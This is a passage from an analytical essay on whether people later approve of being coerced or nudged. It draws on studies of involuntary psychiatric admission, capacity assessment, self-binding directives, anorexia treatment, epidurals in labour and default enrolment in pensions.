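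Staff can also try to repair some of the damage by reviewing a coercive measure with the patient afterwards. In a randomised trial at six hospitals in and around Berlin, staff discussed with patients what had happened and how they had reached the decision. The researchers assigned patients to this review or to ordinary care without asking them first, since the two differed little, and sought their consent to be interviewed shortly before discharge. Wullschleger, Vandamme and colleagues (2023) report in *Relationship between perceived coercion and perceived justification of coercive measures* that the review reduced symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but reduced perceived coercion only among women. Benefits found in one subgroup often disappear in repeat trials, so the result for post-traumatic stress is more interesting.

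Wullschleger and colleagues then compared how distressing 97 patients from the trial had found the measure with why they thought staff had used it. Patients rated each of 11 possible reasons from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). German law allows seclusion and restraint when someone is an acute danger to themselves or others, but patients gave danger to themselves the lowest average rating, 1.6, and danger to others 2.0. They rated their own restlessness at 2.6 and staff incompetence at 2.4. So even patients who accepted that their condition played a part in the measure often did not accept the reason that made it lawful.

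Patients who blamed the staff, for example for acting arbitrarily or offering no alternatives, reported considerably more distress. Those who attributed the measure to their own condition reported no less distress than others. The first result is partly due to overlap in what was measured, because some items on the distress questionnaire are about whether the measure was justified. This overlap doesn't explain the second result, which is consistent with the American finding that people can come to believe they needed to be in hospital and still feel just as coerced as before. Explaining to a patient how ill she was may therefore win her agreement without making the experience less distressing.

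### Whether borderline admissions help

Even if most patients did approve, they could be mistaken about whether the admission had helped them, since they can't know what would have happened otherwise. Comparing them with people whom doctors sent home is little help if the doctors sent home the healthier ones. Psychiatric News' *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (2026) reports that nearly a third of people treated for a first episode of psychosis or mania start treatment involuntarily, and that they function less well than the others five years later, but they may well have been more ill from the beginning.

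*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids this problem by studying Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When a person is brought to an emergency department there for possible commitment, a doctor must examine them within two hours. Whichever doctor is free takes the next case, so which doctor a patient gets within a given hospital and shift is close to random. Those doctors differ greatly in how readily they commit people. One near the lenient end admits 64 per cent of patients, and one near the strict end admits 93 per cent.

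If lenient doctors see 1,000 patients and admit 640, while strict doctors see 1,000 similar patients and admit 930, the additional 290 are judgement calls, people whom only some doctors would admit. If about three more of the strict doctors' patients die, hospitalising those 290 must have led to the three deaths, or roughly one death for every hundred such admissions. Economists call this an *instrumental variable* method because the doctor's strictness is an instrument that varies admission without varying how ill the patients are.

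Emanuel and colleagues studied 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65 between 2014 and 2023. About 43 per cent of the people evaluated were judgement calls. Among them, the researchers estimate that admission raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent, or one extra death for every hundred people admitted. They estimate that it also raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3 to 5.9 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *Is involuntary hospitalization working?* (2025) quotes a later abstract of the paper, in which admission more than doubles the risk of death. Only the deaths bear directly on a paternalistic justification, since the violence mostly harms other people.

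Disruption to patients' lives may be part of the explanation. Earnings fell by $1,128, or about 19 per cent, in the following quarter, and more people who had not recently used a homeless shelter moved into one. The researchers found no sign that admission led people to take their medication more reliably or use more outpatient care.

The essayist Freddie deBoer rejects the finding in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He objects that the hospitalised patients may have been sicker to begin with, and he doubts that patients were assigned to doctors by chance. The first objection would invalidate a simple comparison of people who were and weren't hospitalised, but the study compares the patients of strict and lenient doctors. The second does apply to the study, and Emanuel and colleagues tested it. Patients' recorded characteristics predicted whether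 they were admitted, but not how strict a doctor they got. Unrecorded characteristics could still differ, although it is hard to see how a triage queue would sort patients by those and not by anything on their charts.

A more serious worry is that strict and lenient doctors may differ in other ways. A doctor who sends more people home may also be better at calming them down or arranging help, in which case some of the apparent harm of admission would reflect the benefit of seeing a better doctor. The researchers point out that different doctors treat patients on the ward, which reduces this worry, but they accept that nobody can directly test the assumption that strict and lenient doctors differ only in how readily they admit people. A reader of Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), the researchers' own summary of the study, pointed out that the effect is not significant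 for people referred by the police. The researchers replied that there were too few such cases to tell.

The result also doesn't cover patients whom every doctor would admit. Allegheny County's doctors committed 78 per cent of the people they evaluated, so borderline patients there are probably less ill than borderline patients in a place that commits a far smaller share. Those sicker patients might benefit from commitment.

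People sent home in Allegheny County usually leave with a referral to voluntary outpatient care, which is roughly what the dissatisfied English patients said they had wanted. The study therefore compares hospital with that kind of care, though only for borderline patients. On this evidence, many of the dissatisfied English patients may have been right that the gentler option was better.

Asking patients later whether they endorsed their admission could hardly have revealed this. Patients who died can't be surveyed, and the survivors would not notice one extra death per hundred patients. Patients who lose a job may blame their illness instead of the admission. A hospital could therefore have a high approval rate while doing net harm to its borderline patients. However, the same lottery could give studies of approval a fair comparison with people whose wishes were followed, which they have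 lacked. Researchers would need to interview patients of both strict and lenient doctors, including those who went home, and ask all of them whether the doctor had decided correctly.

### The dispute over abolition

Patient organisations have campaigned for decades to reduce involuntary care, and leading ones want to abolish it. Their position shaped the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which severely limits coercion in the countries that have signed it. In 2017 Dainius Pūras, then the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health, called for the "radical reduction and eventual elimination" of treatment without consent. He argued that judgements of dangerousness often rest on prejudice, and that the threat of compulsion frightens people away from seeking help. The Danish patients argued that people with psychiatric illnesses should have the same right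 to refuse treatment as people with physical ones.

Many clinicians reply that these organisations do not represent most people with severe mental illness, some of whom would deteriorate badly without involuntary care. This is partly a disagreement about facts. In *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare*, Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues (2026) collected 291 qualitative studies from 1991 to 2025, mostly based on interviews, to see what patients in general report. Of these, 279 contain at least one negative experience of coercion and 167 contain at least one positive one. Roughly a third of the underlying research projects were not designed to study coercion, but patients brought it up anyway.

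Nyttingnes and colleagues explicitly warn against taking those numbers to mean that 96 per cent of patients had a bad experience. A study counts as negative if a single participant reports something negative. If only one patient in five had a bad experience and each study interviewed 15 people, about 96 per cent of the studies would still include at least one such patient.

The same problem weakens an argument the review makes against the "thank you" theory. Studies that interviewed people during an involuntary admission and studies that interviewed them afterwards were about equally likely to contain positive experiences, whereas a marked difference might have suggested that people come to approve of their admission. But even if the share of patients with something positive to say doubled from 30 to 60 per cent after discharge, nearly every study of 15 people would contain a positive experience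 at both times. The surveys are much better evidence on whether people change their minds. The review does establish that the organisations' complaints extend beyond a few activists, and that some patients value what coercion did for them.

Some psychiatrists now partly agree with the critics. In Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, a psychiatrist who at first couldn't believe the Allegheny County results accepts them after a long search for the flaw. Emergency doctors are usually advised to admit when in doubt. The psychiatrist would reverse this advice, so that doctors commit someone only if other doctors would agree that it was necessary. Doctors do otherwise, the article explains, because they may be sued if a patient they sent home dies, but face no penalty if a patient they admitted loses his home and dies three months later.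 The psychiatrist wants more crisis houses and other alternatives, but doesn't expect them to eliminate involuntary admission, and thinks that cutting admissions before building alternatives would end badly.

Approval rates cannot decide between that position and abolition. If compulsory treatment violates a right, the approval of 63 patients does not justify compelling the 37 who did not approve, just as public support for a search policy does not entitle the police to enter the homes of people who object. But the rates are a problem for abolitionists, because some patients say that they needed help and could not have agreed to it at the time. By their own later judgement, respecting their refusal would have failed them. Clinicians cannot reliably identify these patients in advance, and patients who deny being ill, for whom compulsion seems most necessary, are the least likely to approve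 afterwards.

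## People whose judgement returns: capacity, advance instructions and illness

Researchers usually calculate approval rates by giving every answer the same weight, although some patients have recovered by the time of the interview and others are still very ill. The only reason to give a patient's later judgement more weight than the refusal that doctors overrode is that she can now judge better, but few studies have checked whether she can.

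### How doctors assess capacity

*Decision-making capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, so a patient can lack it for one choice and have it for another. Assessors look for four abilities. Suppose a doctor offers a man with psychosis an antipsychotic drug. The man shows *understanding* if he can explain what the drug is for and what its risks are. He shows *appreciation* if he sees that this information applies to him. He would lack appreciation if he could recite the symptoms of psychosis but was certain that his neighbours had faked his diagnosis. He shows *reasoning* if he can compare life with and without the drug in light of what he wants. He must also be able to *express a choice*.

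A common tool is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, an interview in which the assessor describes the patient's illness and options and scores the patient on each ability. The scores guide the assessor's judgement but do not replace it. According to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, most jurisdictions assume that adults have capacity unless there is evidence against it, and apply a stricter standard when the consequences are severe and lasting.

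In principle, the test assesses how a person decides, not what he decides. A man who would rather hear voices than gain a lot of weight may have capacity even if his doctor thinks he is being foolish. But the two are hard to separate when clinicians assess appreciation. A patient who denies being ill fails this part of the test if the diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, he may understand his situation better than his doctors do.

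### What patients say once they regain capacity

Between February 2006 and June 2007, researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in south London interviewed 200 of 350 people admitted in succession to three psychiatric wards. They found that 115 lacked the capacity to make the main decision about their treatment, which was either whether to take medication or whether to be in hospital. They reassessed the capacity of 94 of these patients after a month or at discharge, whichever came first. They asked the patients whether the right decisions had been made on their behalf only after this reassessment, so that the answers could not influence it.

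Of the 35 patients who had regained capacity, 29 (83 per cent) said yes. Another 59 had not regained it, and of the 49 of them who could answer, 20 (41 per cent) said yes. A survey without capacity assessments would have found only the pooled figure of 49 out of 84 (58 per cent), which describes neither group well.

The pooled figure also depends on the share of respondents who have regained capacity. If that share had been 70 per cent instead of 42 per cent, average approval would have been 70 per cent without either group becoming more favourable. The same kind of shift could explain the rise in European approval between one and three months. At the Maudsley rates, the share of patients with capacity, which nobody measured, would have had to grow from about a third to just over half.

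Fourteen of the 35 patients who regained capacity had entered hospital without legal compulsion and may not have objected. But the contrast is just as clear among detained patients.

| Detained patients who agreed that ... | Regained capacity | Had not regained it |
|---|---|---|
| doctors decided for them when they needed it | 90% (19 of 21) | 45% (14 of 31) |
| the decisions were right for them | 81% (17 of 21) | 39% (12 of 31) |
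| doctors decided when they could have decided themselves | 20% (4 of 20) | 68% (21 of 31) |
| doctors made decisions they wish had not been made | 20% (4 of 20) | 59% (19 of 32) |

The questions were asked in both favourable and unfavourable forms, so it is unlikely that the patients were just agreeing with everything. But the sample was small, and sampling error alone gives the 81 per cent figure a range of roughly 58 to 95 per cent.

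Many of the patients were still on the ward and so had reason to please the staff, although the researchers stressed that they themselves were independent of the clinical team. Both groups had the same reason, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them, unless patients who have regained capacity are better at working out what the staff want to hear.

A more serious problem is that the patients who had not recovered might have had good reason to disapprove. A man who has spent a month on a locked ward taking drugs that haven't restored his judgement can sensibly say the decision was wrong. Discarding his answer because he lacks capacity would be like judging an operation only by the patients it cured. *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, a study of emergency surgery for bleeding in the brain, found a similar pattern among people who had not refused treatment. All 27 patients who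 could answer for themselves later approved of the operation, compared with 25 of the 31 for whom somebody else had to answer.

Some of the gap may also come from how capacity is tested, as with scales of insight. Part of regaining capacity is coming to appreciate that one is ill and that treatment might help, and people who believe this will tend to think the doctors were right.

A doctor who overrides a refusal doesn't know whether the patient will recover. Of the 94 patients followed up, only 29 (31 per cent) had both regained capacity within a month and endorsed the decisions. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a scoping review, misapplies the Maudsley study's figure of 83 per cent, giving it as the share of patients who regained capacity. The actual share was 37 per cent. The Maudsley study gives good reason to expect approval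 from people who recover quickly, but not from most people treated against their will.

### Instructions written while well

Some patients have been ill before and can say in advance what they want, so doctors don't have to guess what they will think later. A *self-binding directive* is an instruction to overrule one's own refusal of treatment during a future episode. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, these directives differ from other advance statements in two ways: the person consents beforehand to involuntary admission or treatment, and cannot revoke that consent in the circumstances the directive covers.

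A person usually drafts the directive while well, with help from a clinician who confirms that she has capacity. She describes the signs that she is losing her judgement, the treatment she wants then, and what she would rather avoid. In a crisis, staff compare her behaviour with those signs and reassess her capacity. If she has lost capacity and refuses care, they follow the directive. The Netherlands has had a law for such directives since 2008, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. In England and Wales, these directives have no special legal force, so they are requests that doctors may take into account when deciding whether to detain someone.

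*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) is the first published case report of such a document in use. It follows "Jessica", a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of depression and of *mania*, an abnormally elevated state. She was about to start a new job and feared losing it if she had another manic episode. In her document, she listed heavy spending, sleeplessness and inviting random people into her life as warning signs, and said that she needed to be in hospital if she became psychotically manic.

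When she began to relapse, she initially supported the plan, but as the mania grew worse she rejected it, arguing that she had been depressed when she made it. This was partly true, since the team had postponed a drafting meeting because of her low mood. But the final version included her own note that she was thinking more clearly again and a psychiatrist's assessment that she had capacity. Doctors detained her. Almost a year later, having recovered, she said they had been right to follow the wishes she expressed when well. She kept the self-binding clause but added a request that police attend only if necessary, because the assessment at her home had frightened her.

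Jessica's approval is stronger evidence than approval that comes only afterwards, because the treatment can't have produced a request she made before it. However, the researchers chose her case from a larger project partly because she had relapsed during follow-up and was keen to tell her story. Her case also shows how easily a directive can fail in practice. At least 13 professionals dealt with her during the crisis, and only two used the document to plan her treatment, both psychiatrists from a team with links to the project.

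*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence of how many people might want such a directive. The researchers surveyed the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK in 2017. Of 932 respondents with the disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against. The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of these respondents gave. Support was 82 per cent in this smaller group, partly because neutral respondents were less likely to explain themselves.

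Of the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a sharp change, and some said they became a different person. One gave staff permission to detain them and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Previous detention does not seem to have deterred people from supporting the idea. By the study's figures, 165 of the 193 respondents who had been detained (85 per cent) were supporters, against about 80 per cent of the rest.

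Opponents mostly worried about practical matters, such as a plan going out of date, or believed that their wishes remained valid when they were ill. One respondent enjoyed mania, found it productive, and did far more damage when depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for hospital treatment in both states. Another had a controlling family and feared being bound to a plan forever. Some wanted doctors to decide on the day, unconstrained by a guess from the year before, which was almost the opposite of the objection from those who defended their right to choose.

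The level of support is less certain than the reasons for it. The questionnaire went to 20,134 people and only 5.6 per cent completed it, presumably those most interested in planning ahead. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which encourages agreement. The rest of the question was about respecting an advance care plan during an episode of illness even if the person no longer agrees with it, and did not mention force. Someone can also think directives are a good idea without signing one.

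People also disagree about when a directive should take effect. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023), a review of 50 academic articles, distinguishes *capacity-sensitive* directives, which override a refusal only once the person has lost capacity, from *capacity-insensitive* ones, which override even a competent refusal. Critics compare capacity-insensitive directives to selling oneself into slavery, a contract that John Stuart Mill thought nobody should enforce because it gives away the freedom that makes contracts worth respecting. This objection is much weaker against capacity-sensitive directives, but they may take effect too late for someone who wants help at the first sign of trouble, while she can still refuse coherently.

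Most of Gergel and colleagues' respondents seemed to assume that loss of capacity would trigger the directive and would be obvious. For people whose judgement fades gradually, a directive can't fully provide both early help and respect for competent refusals, because the two conflict.

### Anorexia and changed values

Anorexia is harder because there may be no earlier, settled view to return to. Patients often experience the desire to be thin as their own rather than as a symptom. A patient may understand that anorexia can kill, accept that it could kill her, reason consistently, and still put thinness before survival. *Perspectives on Involuntary Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, a review, cites research in which patients' values changed so that weight overshadowed the rest of their lives. If doctors treat this ranking as incapacity, they are judging what she wants as well as how she decides,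 but otherwise they may have to let her starve because of a value she would lose on recovering.

Guarda, Pinto and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, studied 139 people with anorexia or bulimia on a specialist programme at Johns Hopkins in the United States. On arrival, 46 did not agree that they needed to be in hospital. Two weeks later, 20 of them (43 per cent) had changed their minds, although the patients as a group felt just as coerced as before.

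Among the adults, 17 of 30 (57 per cent) changed their minds, compared with 3 of 16 patients under 18 (19 per cent). All the adults had signed themselves in, though often under pressure from families, employers or clinicians, while a parent had admitted each of the minors. So the patients whose refusal someone else could overrule were less likely to change their minds. With only 16 minors, the study can't show whether compulsion, age or something else explains the difference.

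Guarda and colleagues also grouped patients who chose the neutral midpoint with those who denied needing hospital, so some of the 20 may have moved only one step on the scale. The patients answered while still in treatment, and complete data were available for fewer than half of the 299 eligible people. The researchers expected more patients to change their minds by discharge and afterwards, as they regained weight and their thinking recovered from the effects of starvation.

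That may not hold for people whose illness persists. Kotilahti, Ruusunen and colleagues (2026), in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, interviewed 20 people in Finland at least seven years after their first treatment. Twelve had been treated involuntarily. Participants often remembered involuntary treatment as traumatic, but some accepted that it had been necessary. One woman was grateful that treatment had improved her physical condition, but said that it had not taken away the illness "one bit", that both experiences had been awful, and that she rather wished they had not happened. A yes-or-no question about whether the doctors were right would miss most of her view.

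Participants also described symptoms returning, often more strongly, soon after they left hospital. Because the researchers sought out people with long-lasting illness, we can't infer from the study how common such views are among all patients. But it does show what an interview two weeks into treatment can miss, since a patient who agrees then that she needed help may think differently after her third relapse.

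There is more agreement when death is close. For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had anorexia or had recently had it. The participants considered compulsion appropriate when the condition was life-threatening. Like the Danish patients, they supported a general rule, but not necessarily its use on themselves.

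### Pain relief in labour

People who aren't ill can also change their wishes and later change them back. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked women about pain relief before, during and after childbirth. A month before the birth and in early labour, they generally preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, their preference shifted towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, they again preferred to have avoided anaesthesia.

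A *discount function* describes how much less people care about an outcome the further away it is. Suppose a woman values pain relief at 6 and having given birth without anaesthesia at 10, but will only feel the second benefit a day after the first. One simple formula divides each value by one plus the delay in days:

- Thirty days before labour, relief is worth 6/31, or about 0.19, and avoiding anaesthesia 10/32, or about 0.31. She prefers to avoid anaesthesia.
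- In labour, relief is worth 6/1 = 6 and avoiding anaesthesia 10/2 = 5. She asks for relief.
- Afterwards she no longer discounts either, so she compares 6 with 10 and wishes she had gone without.

On this account, women who make the request in labour give too much weight to the immediate pain. But the same reversal would appear if women learned during labour how much it hurts and later forgot. Their request in labour would then be better informed than their preferences before or afterwards. Comparing first-time mothers with women who have given birth before could distinguish the two explanations, since experienced women should change their minds less if information is the cause.

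*Maternal Satisfaction and Pain Control in Women Electing Natural Childbirth* (Kannan, Jamison and Datta, 2001) followed 47 women in Boston who had planned a natural birth. Twenty-four asked for an epidural and 23 did not. Those who had the epidural reported much less pain, but 88 per cent of them were less satisfied with the birth than the women who had not had one. Some felt that asking for it was a failure, or worried about its effect on the baby.

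The women who asked for an epidural may have had longer and more painful labours, which could have disappointed them with or without one. The researchers also had no comparison group of women who asked and were turned down, so their results don't show that staff should have refused these requests. Studies also disagree about how epidurals affect satisfaction. In *Patient Preferences for Outcomes Associated With Labor Epidural Analgesia*, women who had given birth rated their satisfaction with the epidural at a median of 9 out of 10, while a separate group of pregnant women expected 8. *Quality of Childbirth Care in Women Undergoing Labour* also found that epidural users were more satisfied soon after the birth.

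### Which moment should count

It doesn't seem right to always follow the longer-lasting preference. Jessica wanted the same thing before and after her episode, and only her manic wish differed. Many of the women in Christensen-Szalanski's study fit the same pattern, but few people think a midwife should refuse a woman an epidural because she will wish next month that she had gone without. Ethicists who have compared birth plans to self-binding directives argue that a woman's clear request in labour should prevail over her plan, even if pain has somewhat reduced her ability to decide.

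One difference is capacity. A woman in labour can usually understand what an epidural does and weigh it against what she wanted before, while Jessica had lost the ability to judge her own situation. Another is that the woman in labour has to endure the pain, while her later self, who wishes she had gone without the epidural, no longer feels it. Her later preference is a good reason for the midwife to remind her of her plan and offer other methods first, if she has asked for that in advance, but a poor reason to refuse her the epidural.

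The articles that Stephenson and colleagues reviewed in 2023 disagree about this partly because they use "autonomy" in different senses. Of the 50 articles, 38 contain the argument that self-binding directives promote autonomy, and 26 contain the argument that they diminish it. A directive can do both for the same person. Overruling Jessica's refusal reduced her freedom to do what she wanted that day but helped her live by her longer-term plans. Calling the well self the "authentic" one doesn't settle which of these matters more, especially for people who value their mania.

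Capacity is the best available guide to whose view should prevail, but it works better for some conditions than others. The case for an override is strongest when someone with capacity asks for it, then loses capacity and refuses, and later regains capacity and endorses what was done. Jessica's case fits this description. Many people with anorexia could never fit it, because the illness often starts in childhood. In the Finnish study the average age at onset was 12, so doctors had no adult view from before the illness to follow. In such cases they have to rely on what they expect the patient to think after recovery, and some patients do not recover.

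## Defaults and other nudges: what people say after being steered

When an employer enrols an office worker in a pension plan by default, nobody doubts her capacity to decide for herself. If she doesn't opt out, we still need to ask her whether she endorses what the employer did, because people stay with defaults for several reasons, some of which have little to do with approval.

### Why people stay with a default

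The simplest reason defaults work is *inertia*. Opting out takes effort, so people put it off or never think about it. A default can also work as *implied advice*, if people assume that whoever set it thought it was the best option for them. Or it can serve as a *reference point*, from which people count any change as a gain or a loss. People tend to value things more when giving them up than when acquiring them. An employee enrolled in a pension plan may therefore see leaving as the loss of a pension, while one who has to sign up may see joining as a loss of take-home pay.

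Staying means something different in each case. An employee who stays because she trusts her employer's judgement has at least expressed that trust, but one who never opened the letter has expressed no view of the pension. One who has come to think of the pension as hers may sincerely want to keep it, but she might have wanted just as sincerely to keep the cash if that had been the default.

*Default as advice?* tried to separate the effect of inertia from that of implied advice by asking 1,076 people to make hypothetical decisions about how a Dutch pension fund should invest. Preselecting an option raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points. When the preselection implied no advice, the share still rose by 11 to 22 points, so a default clearly works without advice. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance, so the experiment can't tell us how much the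 advice matters.

British employers had automatically enrolled 10 million people in pensions by 2019. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Who leaves their pension after being automatically enrolled* reports that about 10 per cent of the employees affected actively choose not to save. But not all of the other 90 per cent have endorsed their enrolment. According to the Money and Pensions Service's *Nest Insight 2015 taking the temperature of auto enrolment* (2015), the main reasons people gave in a survey for staying included that it was the easiest option, that their employer contributed, and that they were ready to start saving. The last two are much better evidence of approval than the first.

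### What two defaults reveal about preferences

A company that has tried both defaults can learn more. Suppose that it at first enrols only new employees who sign up, and 50 out of 100 do. It then starts enrolling everyone who doesn't opt out, and 85 out of 100 stay in. If the two groups of employees are alike, each hundred contains:

- 50 people who save under either policy, since they save even when they have to sign up;
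- 15 who refuse under either policy, since they refuse even when they have to opt out;
- 35 who follow the default.

The first 65 choose consistently, and 50 of them (77 per cent) prefer to save. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed this method. If *a* is the share who enrol under opt-in and *b* the share enrolled under opt-out, the share of consistent choosers who prefer to save is

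*a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*).

They applied it to a large American health care and insurance firm that switched to automatic enrolment in April 1998. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent before the switch and 85.9 per cent after. These rates imply that 63.2 per cent of employees would make the same choice under either default, and that 77.7 per cent of those employees preferred to enrol.

The calculation rests on four assumptions, each of which could fail:

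- *The default does not change what people want.* This fails if being in the plan makes someone value a pension more. It could also fail if employees took the default as advice, but employees whom the firm had not automatically enrolled did not move their contributions to the new default rate, as they might have done if they thought the firm was recommending it.
- *The employees under the two policies are alike.* Those hired before and after the switch had similar recorded characteristics.
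- *People who choose the same thing under both defaults prefer it.* This fails if someone refuses to save under both because he is impatient, and would think better of it if he weren't.
- *Nobody does the opposite of the default.* This fails if some employees sign up when they have to ask, but opt out when someone else enrols them.

Without the last assumption, up to 15 of the 50 people who signed up in the round-number example might be contrarians who would have opted out of automatic enrolment. Only 35 people would then certainly prefer saving. So most employees could enrol under both policies even though most would rather not.

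Even if all four assumptions hold, they don't show what the 35 people who follow the default prefer. The share of all employees who prefer to save could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if none of the followers do, to 85 per cent, if all of them do. This gap is serious because the default changes only the followers' saving. Goldin and Reck estimated the followers' preferences in several ways.

| Further assumption about followers at the American firm | Followers who prefer to enrol |
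|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% |
| They follow the default because the choice matters too little to them to be worth the effort | 56.1% |

The 77.7 per cent estimate is probably too high. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000, and the consistent choosers among them were much keener to enrol. Automatic enrolment therefore had the most influence on low-paid employees, who had the weakest preference for enrolling. Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most consistent choosers preferred not to enrol.

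Some of them may have had a good reason not to enrol. Employees who left the firm within two years lost its contributions to their pension, and groups in which many people left early were also the least keen to enrol. A critic could say that the default enrolled people who had sensibly decided against the plan, or would have if they had thought about it.

If 71 per cent of followers of the default prefer to enrol, automatic enrolment gives 71 out of every 100 what they want, and opt-in gives it to only 29. At 56 per cent, the numbers are closer, at 56 and 44. Here "prefer" means what employees would actively choose when hired. A woman who would opt out at 25 counts as preferring not to save, even if she will regret not saving at 65, so finding out whether people later endorse being enrolled requires asking them later.

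### How people feel after following or refusing a default

Critics fear that nudges undermine *autonomy*, which experimenters usually measure by asking people how much a choice felt like their own. *Experiencing default nudges* (Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström, 2024) reports three online experiments with 2,083 people. In the third, each participant received a bonus of 20 cents and could keep it or give it to hurricane relief. 44 per cent gave when giving was the default, 36 per cent when there was no default, and 26 per cent when keeping the money was the default. Average autonomy ratings were about 7.9 out of 9 in all three groups, and satisfaction with the choice did not differ.

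People whom the default steered towards giving saw slightly more of a threat to their freedom to choose (2.95 out of 9, against about 2.5 in the other groups), but they were no more likely to object to how the researchers had presented the choice. The question about the presentation is the experiment's closest measure of later endorsement. Satisfaction with a donation is a less direct measure, because people can be satisfied without having noticed the steering, which they would have to know about to endorse.

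These averages could still hide some discontent. The default changed the choices of only about 18 or 19 people in every hundred. Even if each of them had felt almost a full point less autonomous, the group average would have fallen by less than 0.2 points, which the experiment could well have missed. Michaelsen and colleagues also acknowledge that people may believe they are in control whatever happens. If so, high ratings would be poor evidence of actual control.

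Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, compared how people expect to feel with how they do feel. They asked online survey participants to volunteer for a version that took five minutes longer, for no extra pay. In one experiment with 454 people, 61 per cent agreed when the longer version was preselected and 45 per cent when neither version was. The two groups felt equally autonomous and satisfied.

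In the next experiment, some of the 1,322 participants made the choice and others only imagined making it. Those who imagined a default and read an explanation of how it works expected to feel less autonomous than those who imagined no default (3.69 against 3.90 out of 5). Those who actually faced the default did not report feeling less autonomous, whether or not they read the explanation. However, the default did not significantly change what people chose in this experiment, so they had little steering to object to. The default did change choices in the previous experiment, but participants there read no explanation of it.

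An earlier experiment by Michaelsen and colleagues partly fills this gap. Participants imagined choosing appliances for a new flat, and the researchers told some of them in advance which way the default would push them. Those who understood this still chose an average of 7.3 green appliances out of ten when green was the default and 4.1 when it was not, and felt just as autonomous. However, the choices were hypothetical, so no one actually paid the extra rent.

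Arvanitis, Kalliris and Kaminiotis (2019), in *Are defaults supportive of autonomy?*, found that a default can reduce people's sense of autonomy. They asked 139 psychology students in Crete to choose a hypothetical health insurance plan. Some saw a tick beside one plan and read that the European Union had preselected it. With three plans to choose from, these students felt less strongly that the choice came from their own thinking (5.1 out of 7, compared with 6.2 without a default). With nine plans, the default made no difference, perhaps because students welcomed help with a harder choice.

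The Cretan experiment was small, and the default did not affect the students' other ratings, such as whether they felt they had a choice. The insurance was supposed to benefit the student who chose it, whereas the defaults in the other experiments benefited a charity, the environment or the researchers. People may forgive a push towards generosity more easily than one that suggests they can't look after themselves. The students may also have been accurate, since those who took the default gave lower ratings than those who rejected it, and someone who takes a ready-made suggestion hasn't done all the thinking herself.

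### Disclosing a default and letting people choose again

A stricter test is to tell people about a default and let them reconsider. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked highly educated Americans, with an average age of about 50, to fill in a hypothetical *advance directive*. This form records the treatment someone wants if they are dying and can't speak for themselves. It asked about five life-prolonging treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. The researchers randomly gave each participant a form with preselected answers that favoured either comfort or prolonging life. Either before or after participants filled it in, the researchers told them about the defaults and explained that other people had received the opposite ones. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing preselected.

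| Form | Chose comfort after a comfort default | Chose comfort after a life-prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Second form, told in between | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told beforehand | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

About two thirds of the default's effect remained among those who learned about it between the two forms. On average across the treatments, at least 11 of every 100 people gave a final answer that depended on which default they got, although they knew that the researchers had assigned it at random and they could change their answer with almost no effort. If asked whether they stood by their decision, they could have said yes, but they would have said the same about the opposite decision if they had been given the other default.

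Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the first form may have led people to think of reasons for the default, which would be a kind of rationalisation. They also suggest that people may have wanted to be consistent or couldn't be bothered to think again. Consistency and lack of effort would matter less in a real directive, where more is at stake.

The defaults did not affect answers to a more general question about goals. Over three quarters of participants put comfort before a longer life whichever default they saw. Presumably most had a firm view on that but not on dialysis. If so, defaults most affect people who have no settled preference, whose later approval is also the weakest evidence of what they wanted before. In an earlier study, however, defaults did change the general goals that seriously ill patients chose in real directives.

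The timing of disclosure may also affect what people think of whoever set the default. *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges* (Michaelsen, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the three experiments above, reports that people who learned about a default only after choosing thought worse of the person responsible. Participants generally judged defaults fair, but less fair than no nudge. An employer who surveys staff without mentioning the default might therefore get more favorable answers than one who explains it first.

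### Automatic pension enrolment in hindsight

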